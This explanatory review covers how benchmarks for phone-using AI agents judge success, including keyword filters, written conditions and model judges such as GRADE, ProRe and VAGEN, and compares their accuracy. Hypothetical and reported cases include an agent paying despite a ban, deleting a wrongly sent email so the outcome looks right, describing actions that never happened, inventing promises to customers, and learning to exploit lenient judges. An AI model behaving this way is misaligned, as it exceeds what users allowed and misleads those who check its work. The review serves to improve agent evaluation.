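*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) uses written conditions only as a first filter. It has 340 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Of these, 300 involve a single app and come in sets of three, each task harder than the last. In the food delivery app Deliveroo, for example, the agent first searches for McDonald's, then looks for fries at one of its restaurants, and finally adds three portions to the basket and checks the basket. The other 40 tasks involve two or three apps. *OpenMobile-2* used SPA-Bench in 2026 to test its agent on real devices.

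For each single-app task, annotators chose words that must appear on the final screen. For the hardest Deliveroo task, these are "order" and "fries". After the run, a program extracts the text from the last screenshot and looks for the words. If they aren't there, it works backwards through the earlier screenshots. A run with no match fails immediately. If there is a match, GPT-4o receives the task, the screenshots and the actions, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* that GPT-4o decides only ambiguous matches, but according to the appendix of SPA-Bench, it decides all of them.

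The keywords alone are too loose to establish success. For calculating 1 + 1, the keyword is "2", which also appears on a calculator's keypad. For a flight from Shanghai to London, the keywords are the two city names, so a search from London to Shanghai would also match. The keyword filter can wrongly fail a run if it misreads the text, but only the model can pass a run.

The filter mainly reduces calls to the model, by 31.3% on English single-app tasks and 67.0% on Chinese ones. The larger reduction is probably partly due to the choice of agents, because one of the two that Chen and colleagues used to check the Chinese tasks succeeded less than 3% of the time. The researchers chose no keywords for tasks that span several apps, because these can end on many different screens.

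SPA-Bench also counts a run as a success if the agent completes the task but continues until it reaches the step limit. Counting these overdue runs can raise a score substantially. The agent SeeAct completed 39.3% of the English single-app tasks. It reached the step limit in 77.3% of its runs and had completed the task in 27.6% of those, so overdue runs contributed 21.3 percentage points to its score. Under MobileBench-OL's rule, which excludes such runs, SeeAct would have scored 18.0%.

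### What different errands leave on the screen

How well a condition works depends on what the app shows after the agent finishes the task. A shopping cart is one of the easier cases because its page lists the items and quantities. Chen and colleagues tell the agent to add sunglasses to an Amazon cart and then "Confirm that this item is in the cart", so that the cart page appears in the trajectory.

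Sending an email may produce only a brief message on the screen, and Chen and colleagues warn their model judge that screenshots can miss quick pop-ups. Their Gmail task therefore tells the agent to check the email in the Sent folder, which can show the recipient and the text but not whether the email arrived. The task's only keyword is "paper", the subject of the email, which would also appear in an unsent draft.

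Extra instructions, such as opening the Sent folder after sending an email, make a run easier to check, but they also change the task. Few users would ask an assistant to do this, and an agent that sent the right email without opening the folder would fail.

A sound condition for moving a file in cloud storage would require a view of the file in its new folder and a later view of the old folder without it, because copying the file would also make it appear in the new folder. Testers can write the second requirement using LlamaTouch's rule for absent elements. SPA-Bench has a similar task on the phone's own storage, where the agent creates a folder called "Agent created 2" and moves it to Documents. The task's keywords, "agent" and "created", appear on the screen both before and after the move, so finding them doesn't show that the folder was moved.

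A confirmation page would be the clearest evidence that an agent had booked travel, but many tests stop before the agent can reach one. In MobileBench-OL, a car rental task ends before the agent fills in the order form, so a condition can check the city, the times and the type of car, but not whether the agent could have completed the booking. Most of the Booking.com and Expedia tasks in SPA-Bench involve searches, saved trips or settings.

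### The cost of writing and updating conditions

Conditions on screen elements work only if the phone provides a readable list of those elements, called the view hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues could not read this list in apps built with WebView, an Android component that displays web pages inside an app, so they could not check those apps. They considered such apps a small minority. Reading the text from screenshots, as SPA-Bench does, avoids this problem but loses the identifiers that distinguish a starting point from a destination.

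Wu and colleagues wrote success conditions for 80 live apps, although Sui and colleagues described the complete screen layout of such apps as inaccessible. Both can be right because a condition needs only a few readable elements.

Each condition is short, and the ones for the avatar and subway tasks take a few lines, far fewer than a typical state check in AndroidWorld. Most of the work is recording the task, collecting more runs and reviewing the verdicts, which has to be repeated for each new task. *D-GARA* (2025) reduces this work by reusing conditions. Many apps mark every completed action of one type in the same way, so one condition for "like" can serve every "like" task in an app.

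Conditions also need updating when an app changes. If Bilibili renamed "Shuffle" to "Random", the program would mark every correct run of the avatar task as a failure, without warning that the condition was out of date. Wu and colleagues therefore list the exact version of each app and plan to release the installation files. When they tried the latest versions two months after building the test, agents' results changed by no more than 5%. They attribute the changes to the apps' new interfaces, but don't separate runs in which the agent had more trouble from runs in which a condition no longer matched.

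## How does an AI model judge a whole run?

A model judge uses the meaning of a task instead of a fixed list of screen elements, so it can still work after changes that would break a written condition. If Bilibili renamed "Shuffle" to "Random", a judge given the screens before and after the tap could still recognise a random profile picture. It can also accept a route that the task's writer didn't anticipate. However, nobody can inspect its rule in advance, and its verdict depends on what the model detects in the screenshots.

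### What the judge receives and returns

Wang and colleagues wrote a simple judge to compare with more elaborate ones. It receives the user's instruction, every action in order, and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run, each shrunk so that its longer side is at most 600 pixels. The judge returns a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, a confidence level (high, medium or low), and a reason of one or two sentences.

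They also adapted judges from existing tests, including SPA-Bench, the phone test AndroidArena, and AgentRewardBench, a study of judges for web agents. These judges use quite different evidence.

| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | List of screen elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge | Up to 48 | As text | Optional |
| SPA-Bench | All | As marks on the screenshots, such as a red dot for a tap | No |
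| AndroidArena | Only if the element lists are missing | As text | Yes, for each step |
| AgentRewardBench | Only the last | As a step-by-step summary | Yes |

A judge uses more tokens (the small pieces of text and image that a model processes) when it is given more evidence. With GPT-5-mini as the model, the simple judge used about 3,500 tokens per run and SPA-Bench's judge used about 21,900, though the two were almost equally accurate.

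A judge that receives only a sample of the screenshots could miss a brief message such as "Added to cart". Sampling rarely mattered in Wang and colleagues' study, because only 12 of their 931 trajectories had more than 48 screens. A more serious problem is that the recording itself can miss a message that appears and disappears between two steps.

The tester's instructions to the judge also affect the verdict. Wang and colleagues tell their judge to consider the outcome, "not the path taken", and to give credit to an agent that corrects its own mistakes. They also tell it to ignore extra actions after the agent has completed the task, unless those actions undo it. These rules suit most errands but work badly when the user has forbidden an action. An agent that puts the right two cables in the cart and then pays for them has, in a sense, completed the task and taken an extra action. The rule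 about extra actions favors passing the run, but a careful judge should fail it because the user said not to pay.

### From the last screen to a list of essential states

*A3* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 201 tasks in 20 widely used apps and tried three increasingly complex designs for the judge. The simplest gives the judge only the last screenshot and its list of elements. This is enough for a task such as opening CNN's notification page, because the last screen shows whether the agent succeeded.

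The final screen isn't enough to judge the cable errand. *ProBench* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which the task is to buy the cheapest wireless mouse. One agent sorts the results by price and picks the first mouse, while another picks a mouse without sorting. Both runs end on a purchase confirmation page showing a wireless mouse, so a judge given only that page passes both.

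The next design in A3 joins all the screenshots into a single image. Chai and colleagues found this accurate for simple tasks with fewer than six screens, but the image of a longer run was so compressed that the judge became unreliable. The cable errand, with nine screens, would be too long for this method.

Their most thorough design therefore splits both the task and the run into smaller pieces. The task becomes a list of essential states in ordinary language. For a one-way flight from Beijing to Shanghai on 20 February for two adults, the list has seven:

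- the Booking.com app is open
- the one-way option is selected
- the departure city is Beijing
- the arrival city is Shanghai
- the date is 20 February
- the number of adults is two
- the search results are on the screen

LlamaTouch also uses essential states, but a program matches them to particular screen elements. In A3, a model decides whether the screenshots show them.

The judge examines the run through a sliding window, which is a short group of consecutive screens that moves from the beginning of the run to the end. At each position *k*, the judge receives the screenshots and element lists in the window, along with the list *E* of essential states, and returns the set *A*_k of states that the agent has reached. The program combines these sets:

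*A* = *A*₁ ∪ *A*₂ ∪ … ∪ *A*_K

The run passes if it reached every essential state (*A* = *E*). The share of essential states reached, |*A*| / |*E*|, serves as a partial score. UI-TARS-7B completed none of the 30 hard tasks but reached 41.8% of their essential states.

A weakness of combining the sets in this way is that a state stays on the list of achievements even if the agent later undoes it. An agent that raised the quantity to two cables and then lowered it to one would still get credit for "the quantity is two". The method is also poorly suited to bans. If a tester added "no order has been placed" to the list, the judge could tick it off in the first window, before the agent had found a cable, and the tick would remain even if the agent later paid.

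Either a person or GPT-4o can write the list of states. Chai and colleagues checked GPT-4o's lists for 30 tasks and found all of them correct, but Yang and colleagues argue that a model's ability to split up tasks limits the method's accuracy. The flight example suggests why both views are reasonable. Almost every state on its list repeats a detail the user gave, so a model can easily write those states. "Cheapest" is harder because the user hasn't said how the agent should establish it.

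Chai and colleagues also wrote conventional success conditions for every task. The model judges passed 21.9% of UI-TARS-7B's runs, while the written conditions passed 16.9%, a difference of about ten runs. The researchers attribute such differences to overly strict conditions. For example, a pop-up might cover an important element just after the agent finishes, and the condition would then fail a run that a model judge would pass. But both methods matched human judges' verdicts equally often on this agent's runs, so the higher success rate isn't necessarily more accurate.

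### Adding a record of what the agent tapped

ProBench has over 200 tasks in 34 Chinese and English apps, and sorts them by what a judge needs to see. For a state-related task, such as looking up a balance in the payment app Alipay, the last screen is enough. A process-related task also requires evidence of how the agent got there. For example, if the task is to find the highest-rated sushi restaurant in Tokyo and open its full menu, the menu page alone doesn't show whether the agent compared ratings.

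For process-related tasks, the judge receives the last screenshot and a written description of each action. Yang and colleagues describe taps in two ways. One uses the accessibility tree, the description of a screen that Android gives to screen readers. After each tap, a program finds the smallest clickable element that contains the tapped point and records its text and description. If both are blank, the program uses the developer's internal name for the element, such as "filter_icon", and adds the descriptions of any elements inside it.

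Some apps label their elements poorly, so the other method relies on screenshots. A program joins the screens from before and after the tap into one image and marks the tapped point, and a model describes what the agent did. The final verdicts agreed somewhat better with human ones under this method, but it needs a model call for every tap. The researchers used the accessibility tree in their main tests.

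For the cable errand, the descriptions would show that the agent tapped "Price: low to high", opened the $4.49 cable and pressed the plus sign once, which would distinguish it from an agent that picked a cable at random. But they wouldn't show why the agent skipped the $3.99 cable, because the agent never tapped it. Skipping it was right because it had 4.3 stars. If it had had 4.6 stars, skipping it would have been wrong, but the taps and the last screen could have been the same, and the judge could have given a false pass.

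A judge can also be too strict about the process. Yang and colleagues treat sorting by price as a crucial step in buying the cheapest mouse, since a choice made without it is effectively random. But an agent could instead scroll through all the results and compare the prices. In tasks like this, the process matters only as evidence that the agent chose the right product, so a judge should accept any process that provides that evidence.

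An agent's steps matter even when the outcome is correct if the user has forbidden something or an action has consequences outside the app. Suppose an agent sends a private email to the wrong person, deletes it from the Sent folder and then sends it to the right person. The Sent folder now looks correct, but the wrong person still has the email. A judge that checks only the outcome, or that gives credit for corrected mistakes, would pass this run.

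### GRADE's two passes

GRADE, the judge that Sui and colleagues built for AndroidDaily, handles bans separately from the work that the agent has to do. Its written guideline for each task has three parts. For the cable errand, they might be:

| Part of the guideline | What it covers | For the cable errand |
|---|---|---|
| Operational obligations | Operations and intermediate states that the task requires, by whatever route | Find the lowest-priced USB-C cable rated above 4.5, set the quantity to two, add it to the cart |
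| Output quality | The quality of what the agent writes or makes | If the agent reports back, it names the right cable and price |
| Negative constraints | Actions that the agent must not take | Do not place an order or pay |

Output quality matters more in tasks such as writing a summary, recommending a TV show or editing a picture, where the agent could carry out all the right operations and still produce something useless.

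GRADE uses a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, and goes through the run in two passes. The evidence pass collects facts, and the verdict pass compares them with the guideline. The user's instruction is *x*, the guideline is *G* and the trajectory is *τ*. The memory *M* and the collection of evidence *P* both start empty.

For each step *t* from 1 to *T*, the evidence pass does three things:

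1. It extracts the relevant evidence: *p*_t = extract(*x*, *G*, *o*_t, *a*_t).
2. It updates the memory: *M* ← update(*M*, *p*_t).
3. It keeps the evidence from that step: *P* ← *P* ∪ {*p*_t}.

It then leaves out uninformative steps and puts the rest into a structured summary, *B* = compile(*x*, *G*, *τ*, *M*, *P*).

The verdict pass works from this summary:

*v*_obl = check(obligations, *B*)

*v*_qual = check(output quality, *B*)

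*v*_neg = check(negative constraints, *B*)

*y* = arbitrate(*v*_obl, *v*_qual, *v*_neg, *B*)

The result *y* is either a pass or a fail. GRADE also returns a diagnosis, which lists the obligations the agent met, any bans it broke and the likely reason for a failure.

The memory holds five kinds of information: the agent's actions, confirmed facts, the particular items the agent is dealing with, comparisons between items, and blockers (anything that stands in the way of the task). During the cable errand, it might fill up like this:

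| Step | What GRADE could store | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | The agent searched for "usb-c cable" | Action |
| 5 | The agent sorted the results by price | Action |
| 6 | $3.99 with 4.3 stars, then $4.49 with 4.6 stars | Comparison |
| 6 | The agent chose the $4.49 cable | Particular item |
| 8 | The quantity is two | Confirmed fact |
| 9 | The app reports that it added the cables to the cart | Confirmed fact |

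Steps 1 and 2 only open the app and the search box, so GRADE could leave them out of the summary. The comparison at step 6 is the most important entry, because it disappears from the screen as soon as the agent opens the $4.49 cable. The final summary shows that the agent met every obligation and broke no ban, so the run passes.

Suppose the agent doesn't stop at step 9. It taps "Buy now", reaches a payment page at step 10 and taps "Pay". At step 11, the app confirms the order and the agent declares success. The memory contains everything from the good run, plus a payment and an order confirmation. The agent still does well on the obligations check, since it found the right cable and put two in the cart. But the negative constraints check finds the payment, and the arbitration step fails the run. The diagnosis can identify step 10 as where the agent went wrong.

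A judge given only the last screen would probably detect this payment too, because the order confirmation is still visible. But if the agent had gone back to the search results before stopping, the last screen would have shown no sign of an order. A3's method could pass the run in either case, as long as its list contained only the positive steps.

The arbitration step also deals with conflicting evidence. For example, Sui and colleagues say an unresolved blocker can force a fail even if the agent seems to have met its other obligations. On the cable errand, the blocker could be a notice that only one cable is in stock. The agent pressed the plus sign and then "Add to cart", so its actions look right, but the shop can't supply the second cable.

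GRADE needs only a new guideline for each new task, not new code, so it is easier to extend than a set of XPath conditions. But someone has to think of everything the guideline should contain. If nobody wrote that the cart must hold exactly two cables, GRADE may not check for an extra one left over from an earlier run. And if the evidence pass misreads a rating of 4.3 as 4.8, the verdict pass will use the wrong number. Sui and colleagues found that false passes came mostly from visual mistakes like this. Adding the verdict pass reduced false passes but did not eliminate them.

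### AutoJudge's five votes and three labels

Alibaba uses a different method for its live test, MobileWorld-Real, which has 409 tasks in 104 apps. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (Zhou, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called AutoJudge, which receives the user's instruction, general criteria for reaching a verdict, and a complete record of the run, with each action next to its screenshot. Five vision-language models independently label the run and write a short reason, and the majority label becomes the verdict. AutoJudge requires at least five model calls per run, or at least 2,045 to test one agent on all the tasks, whereas GRADE requires human work on every task.

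Voting helps most when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose there are only two labels and each judge is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of five is right with probability

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 97.3%.

The real gain is probably smaller because all five judges examine the same screenshots. If no screenshot shows the cart, none of the judges can see it.

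AutoJudge labels each run as pass, failed or environment error. Zhou and colleagues report environment errors separately and leave them out of the success rate. With only two labels, the judge would have to count a lost connection as the agent's failure. However, five votes on three labels can split two, two and one, which leaves no majority.

The trajectory often doesn't show whether the agent or the environment caused a failure. If a search for cables returns an empty page, the shop's server may have failed or the agent may have mistyped the query. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that agent failures and environment errors can look alike, and their judge had more trouble telling them apart than identifying successes.

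Testers also have to decide which obstacles an agent should handle, and their decision affects which runs count. MobileWorld-Real deliberately includes expired logins and CAPTCHAs, and agents are supposed to ask the user to take over when a step needs a person. An agent that meets a login page and taps at random until it runs out of steps has arguably failed, even though the expired login started the trouble. One that asks for help has done the right thing but may still not finish the task.

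### Judges that use the phone

All the judges described so far are passive, meaning they work only from the recording. An active judge can also use the phone after the agent has stopped. On the cable errand, it could open the cart and count the cables, as a tester could by hand.

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the judging between two models. A general-purpose model, called the reasoner, works out what should be true if the agent succeeded. It then writes a short instruction for a second phone-use agent, the evaluator, which goes to the right page and looks. The evaluator must not repeat the original task.

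| Original task | What the evaluator looks for |
|---|---|
| Take one photo | The newest photo in the gallery |
| Create a contact for Hugo Pereira with a given number | The phone number stored for Hugo Pereira |
| Move holiday_photos.jpg from Podcasts to DCIM | Whether the file is in DCIM and no longer in Podcasts |
| Delete an expense called "Rental Income" | Whether that expense is still in the app |

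For the moved file, the original agent doesn't have to open both folders to prove what it did, because the evaluator does so afterwards.

The evaluator then turns its own screens and the agent's trajectory into short factual claims. The reasoner notes where the evaluator's claims confirm, contradict or add to those from the trajectory. For the cable errand, the claim from the trajectory might be "the agent set the quantity to two and added the cables", and the claim from the evaluator's screens might be "the cart contains two USB-C cables". The run passes because these claims agree.

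Checking a result is usually easier than producing it. On AndroidWorld, the agent V-Droid completed 66.7% of the checking tasks and 53.6% of the original tasks. Checking took an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 14.7 for the original tasks. V-Droid still didn't complete a third of the checks, so the reasoner also has to consider that the evaluator may have looked in the wrong place.

Dai and colleagues tested ProRe on runs by three agents on AndroidWorld, where state checks supplied the correct verdicts. ProRe was right 93.7% of the time on average, 5.3 percentage points more than the best passive judge tested. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its passes that are correct with the share of real successes it finds, was 19.4 points higher. About four-fifths of the F1 gain came from one agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which succeeded on only 7.9% of the tasks, or about nine. The size of the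 gain therefore depends heavily on a few runs. On two other sets of phone tasks, ProRe's accuracy was 1.5 and 3.0 points higher than the best passive judge's.

Much of the benefit came from asking the evaluator a good question. When Dai and colleagues replaced the reasoner's instructions with a standard question about the key states of the task, accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with no checking. The standard question reduced false passes from 7.7% of runs to 2.6% but raised false fails from 3.4% to 7.9%, probably because the evaluator often didn't find the evidence and the judge took this as a sign of failure. With the planned questions and the comparison of claims, both error rates were 3.4%.

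The evaluator also has to be good at using a phone. With V-Droid as evaluator, ProRe gave the right verdict on 93.1% of V-Droid's own runs. With the small model Qwen3-VL-4B, this fell to 85.7%, below the best passive judge. ProRe cost about $0.06 per run, compared with $0.01 to $0.02 for the passive judges. Judging one agent on AndroidDaily's 350 tasks would cost only about $22, but each check would also take up a phone for several more steps.

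### Looking at the recording before using the phone

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, argue that ProRe uses the phone too readily and makes too little use of the evidence already in the trajectory. Their judge, VAGEN, is a single agent that goes through up to three stages and stops once it has enough evidence.

1. It reads a summary of the agent's actions and looks at the last screenshot.
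2. If these leave doubt, it picks earlier screenshots to inspect.
3. If the recording still isn't enough, it operates the device itself.

The summary includes only what appeared on the screen and what the original agent did, and omits the agent's plans and analysis. This matters because a weak agent may describe things that never happened, such as adding a cable, and a judge that reads the description may treat it as accurate. VAGEN returns a pass or fail with a confidence level.

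In Cui and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to buy a particular book. The agent has to search for it, place the order and pay, but the judge only has to open the list of orders. On the cable errand, VAGEN might start with the "Added to cart" message, then go back to the results at step 6 to compare the prices and ratings. It would open the cart only if the number of cables in it was still unclear.

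The researchers compared the judges on AndroidWorld, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 both as the agent and as the model behind every judge. VAGEN judged 93.1% of runs correctly, compared with 91.4% for ProRe and 87.9% for the best passive judge. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, that is 108, 106 and 102 correct verdicts, so VAGEN led ProRe by only two runs. The difference was larger on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks, where VAGEN matched human verdicts 92.9% of the time and ProRe 87.3%. VAGEN used about half as many screenshots as ProRe there.

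Cui and colleagues present another comparison as proof that verifying is easier than acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.1% of the AndroidWorld tasks as an agent but gave the right verdict on 93.1% as a judge. The comparison overstates the difference in difficulty, because a judge that guesses between pass and fail will be right about half the time, while an agent that taps at random will complete almost no tasks.

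These gains may differ on live apps. Most of the evidence comes from simulated environments, where little changes while the judge is checking. On a live app, a shop could change a price or remove a product between the agent's last action and the judge's first. The cart also shows only its current contents, so if it holds three cables, the judge needs a record from before the run to know whether the agent added one too many or an earlier run left one behind.

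A judge that uses the phone can also alter the account. While checking the cart, it could accidentally tap the plus sign or start a purchase. Dai and colleagues therefore tell the reasoner to discard any claim about changes that the evaluator caused. This protects the verdict if the reasoner recognises the accident, but the change stays in the account. Even careful inspection may mark an unread message as read, and a search may change the suggestions that the next agent sees.

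To reduce the risk, Cui and colleagues tell their judge not to change anything important when it checks the same run several times, and a second model examines its actions. They found that the judge seldom altered key evidence even without this restriction. They still recommend running the judge in an isolated environment with limited permissions, and enforcing read-only access in real use to prevent irreversible changes. A tester with an ordinary shopping account may be unable to enforce read-only access, because the login that lets the judge view the cart also lets it buy the items.

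Repeating the check can be even more dangerous. One version of ProRe replays the agent's recorded actions on several emulated phones, then has an evaluator inspect each one. This gives the evaluator several chances to find the evidence in a simulated app, but on a live account, replaying a run that ended in a payment could buy the cables again.

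## How often are the judges wrong, and what does that do to scores?

A judge's accuracy is usually measured as the share of runs on which its verdict of success or failure matches a human label. The best model judges reach about 90% on phone runs, but the remaining errors can double a weak agent's score and slightly lower a strong agent's.

### Thirty judges on the same runs

Wang and colleagues compared 30 judges on MobileJudgeBench, a set of 931 runs from 289 tasks in 59 apps. The tasks come from six existing tests (SPA-Bench, AndroidWorld, A3, AndroidArena, B-MoCA and AndroidLab), and the agents used four models (GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, UI-TARS-72B and Llama-3.3-70B). Nine graduate students labelled the runs, with two to four students on each run, and discussed any disagreements. They found 492 successes and 439 failures, so a judge that guessed would be right about half the time.

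Each judge combines one of six methods with one of five models. The table gives the percentage accuracy of every combination. SPA-Bench's method appears here without its keyword filter.

| Method | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, up to 48 screenshots | 90.9 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| SPA-Bench | 89.8 | 90.6 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
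| AgentRewardBench | 89.3 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| AndroidArena | 87.7 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| A3, essential states | 83.7 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
| A3, last screen only | 83.8 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

The simple judge had the highest accuracy with three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best method with the other two. Wang and colleagues made 25 comparisons, each between the simple judge and another method using the same model. The simple judge was clearly more accurate in 15 and clearly less accurate in none.

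With GPT-5-mini, A3's essential-states method passed a surprisingly low 63.8% of the runs that had actually succeeded. A run has to reach every state to pass, so the judge can fail a successful run by misreading just one. Lowering the requirement to 80% of the states raised the method's accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2%, still well below that of the simple judge.

Judges are more accurate when they see screenshots from the middle of a run, provided that the screenshots are legible. With GPT-5-mini, the simple judge was right 83.8% of the time when it received only the last screenshot and 90.8% with up to 48. Twelve sharper screenshots worked about as well (90.3%), but 192 very small ones did worse (86.7%). WebJudge-7B, a model trained to judge web agents, didn't transfer well to phone apps. It was right 76.3% of the time, slightly less than any of the 30 judges in the table.

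A judge can also give different verdicts on the same run. When Wang and colleagues ran the simple judge three times on 100 trajectories, its verdict changed on 6 of them with GPT-5-mini and on 4 with Gemini 3 Flash. The judge's stated confidence was high for at least 95% of its verdicts and never low, so it doesn't help identify the doubtful cases.

All 931 runs took place on emulated phones without real user accounts, so they leave out much of what makes live runs hard to judge, such as personalised pages and expired logins. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better. Within these limits, the results carried over fairly well from one source to another. The judge that did best on five of the sources was, on average, 2.2 points less accurate on the sixth than the best judge there.

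### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges with almost the same accuracy can produce very different success rates. SPA-Bench's method with Qwen was 80.1% accurate. It passed 98% of successful runs, but also about 40% of failed ones. AndroidArena's method with Claude was 79.0% accurate, but passed only 67% of successful runs and about 7% of failed ones. An agent that completed half its tasks would score about 69% with the Qwen judge and 37% with the Claude judge.

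To find the source of these differences, Wang and colleagues looked for runs that at least four of the five methods taken from existing tests misjudged. They found 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini, 30 of them false fails, and 78 with Qwen, 71 of them false passes. Only 22 runs appeared in both groups, so most of the difficulty came from the model rather than the run.

GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely too much on the last screen. In one run, the agent created the right folder and then moved to another page, and the judges failed it because the folder was no longer visible. In another, the agent added songs to a play queue through a menu but never opened the queue, so no screenshot showed the result.

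When Qwen was wrong, it had mostly overlooked a condition in the request or accepted half-finished work. It passed a run that opened a car park on the map when the task was to find the nearest one. On the cable errand, a judge with this weakness would probably accept any USB-C cable in the cart. Both models also passed runs that ended on a screen that only looked like the right one.

These errors affect rankings as well as scores. Wang and colleagues tested four agents on six sets of tasks and ranked the 24 combinations by success rate, first using human labels and then using each judge's verdicts. The correlation between the human-label ranking and a judge's ranking ranged from 0.69 to 0.97, where 1 means an identical order, and the choice of judge changed a combination's rank by up to 13 places. Because this ranking combines all six sets of tasks, the shifts among agents on a single set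 could be smaller.

A judge's accuracy was a good guide to how well it ranked the combinations, but its precision, the share of its passes that were correct, was no guide. For example, AndroidArena's method with Claude had a precision of 91.1%, among the highest, but ranked the combinations worst because it marked so many successful runs as failures.

A tester can make a judge stricter by requiring more votes. With GPT-5-mini, requiring votes from at least three of the six methods gave 90.0% precision and passed 93.3% of the successful runs. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but passed only 67.4% of the successful runs. With Qwen, even five votes gave only 87.1% precision, because the methods shared the model's tendency to pass failed runs.

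Asking the same model several times may help even less. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested judges of a customer-support agent that uses software tools. Using the majority of three verdicts from one model took about three times as long as using a single verdict and brought no measurable gain. The hardest fault to catch was an invented promise in the agent's reply to the customer. The majority missed it in 42 runs, and in 32 of these all three verdicts missed it.

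### Judges that supply training rewards

Developers also use judges to train agents by rewarding the runs that a judge passes. Wang and colleagues trained a small UI-TARS model four times on AndroidWorld's easier tasks, changing only the source of the reward. The figures for success after training are for each model's best saved version, tested with AndroidWorld's state checks.

| Source of reward | Accuracy against people | Precision | Successes passed | Success after training, easier tasks | Success after training, all 116 tasks |
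|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State checks | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Agents trained with more accurate judges did better, although the state checks had an advantage because they also supplied the final scores. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but the agent trained with GPT-5.2, the stricter judge, did slightly better. A false pass is probably more harmful in training than a false fail because it rewards the agent for doing the wrong thing. The evidence is weak, since the two agents tied at 25.9% on all 116 tasks when training ended.

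An agent trained with a lenient judge may learn to ignore conditions that the judge overlooks. If the developer then uses the same judge to test the agent, the score won't reveal the problem.

### Checks by the developers of live tests

Sui and colleagues checked GRADE, which compares each run with a written guideline, on 879 AndroidDaily runs by all the agents in their study. People reviewed every run in three rounds and found 213 successes and 666 failures. GRADE's verdicts matched theirs 87.4% of the time. The researchers also changed the model inside GRADE while keeping its procedure and guidelines the same.

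| Model inside GRADE | Successes passed, of 213 | Failures passed, of 666 | Accuracy | Success rate reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (the standard version) | 188 | 86 | 87.4% | 31% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 195 | 121 | 84.2% | 36% |
| Seed1.8 | 175 | 105 | 83.7% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 193 | 151 | 80.6% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 190 | 279 | 65.6% | 53% |

People found that 24% of these runs had succeeded. Every version reported a higher rate, and the version with GPT-4o reported more than double. The models differed much more in how many failures they passed than in how many successes. GRADE's verdict pass reduced the standard version's false passes from 106 to 86.

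When most runs fail, accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that marked every one of these runs as failed would have been right 75.8% of the time, well ahead of GPT-4o. The standard version was 87.4% accurate, but 86 of the 274 runs it passed, almost a third, had actually failed.

Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* checks AutoJudge on 666 live runs that have a clear human label. With five votes, AutoJudge agreed with the label on 92.8% of the runs. It passed 455 of the 471 successful runs and wrongly passed 17 of the 166 agent failures. This accuracy isn't directly comparable with GRADE's, because most of these runs succeeded, while most of the runs used to check GRADE failed. On GRADE's mix of successes and failures, AutoJudge's error rates would give an accuracy of about 91%.

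Of the 29 environment errors that people identified, AutoJudge labelled 19 correctly, 9 as agent failures and 1 as a pass. Its labels still gave an overall success rate of 73.8%, compared with 73.9% from the human labels, because its false passes and false fails nearly cancelled out.

Alibaba's researchers describe 92.8% as a conservative estimate of AutoJudge's accuracy, because experts who reviewed the disagreements sided with AutoJudge more often than with the first human label. But this review could only raise the measured accuracy, because it left out runs where AutoJudge and the first annotator agreed, including any that both got wrong.

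MobileBench-OL's written conditions matched human verdicts in 97.5% of runs, more often than either model judge did. Among 1,080 runs, Wu and colleagues counted 534 correct passes, 519 correct fails, 22 false fails and 5 false passes. Because most of the errors were valid runs marked as fails, the measured success rate was 49.9% instead of 51.5%. The check covered only one agent, UI-TARS-1.5, and an agent that takes different routes could receive more false fails.

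Such a check is also less precise when it covers fewer runs. *ANCHOR* (2026) used a model judge to filter training data for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 79.0% to 92.2%. A check of that size could not reliably distinguish a judge as good as GRADE from one as good as AutoJudge.

### How well people judge runs

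All these accuracy figures treat human verdicts as correct, but people often disagree. In MobileJudgeBench, two annotators gave the same verdict on a run 88.4% of the time on average before discussing their disagreements. The best model judges therefore matched the final labels about as often as one annotator matched another.

Untrained people did much worse on difficult live runs. Sui and colleagues asked five non-experts to judge 100 visually ambiguous runs. Without GRADE's written guidelines, each person agreed with the expert label on 49% to 60% of the runs, little better than chance. With the guidelines, agreement rose to 56% to 67%, mainly because people passed fewer runs that looked successful but broke a condition. GRADE agreed with the experts on 73% of the same runs.

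Without guidelines, any two of the five raters agreed on about 74% of runs on average, but a rater agreed with the experts on an average of only 54%. The raters evidently made many of the same mistakes, so a majority vote would have repeated some of them. With guidelines, the raters agreed with the experts more often but with each other slightly less, on about 70% of runs.

Some of the gap may come from different views of the task rather than carelessness. Without a guideline, a reasonable person could accept the Zomato order with the free dessert, while an expert applying a strict rule would fail it. A written guideline settles such questions, but whoever writes it decides what counts as success.

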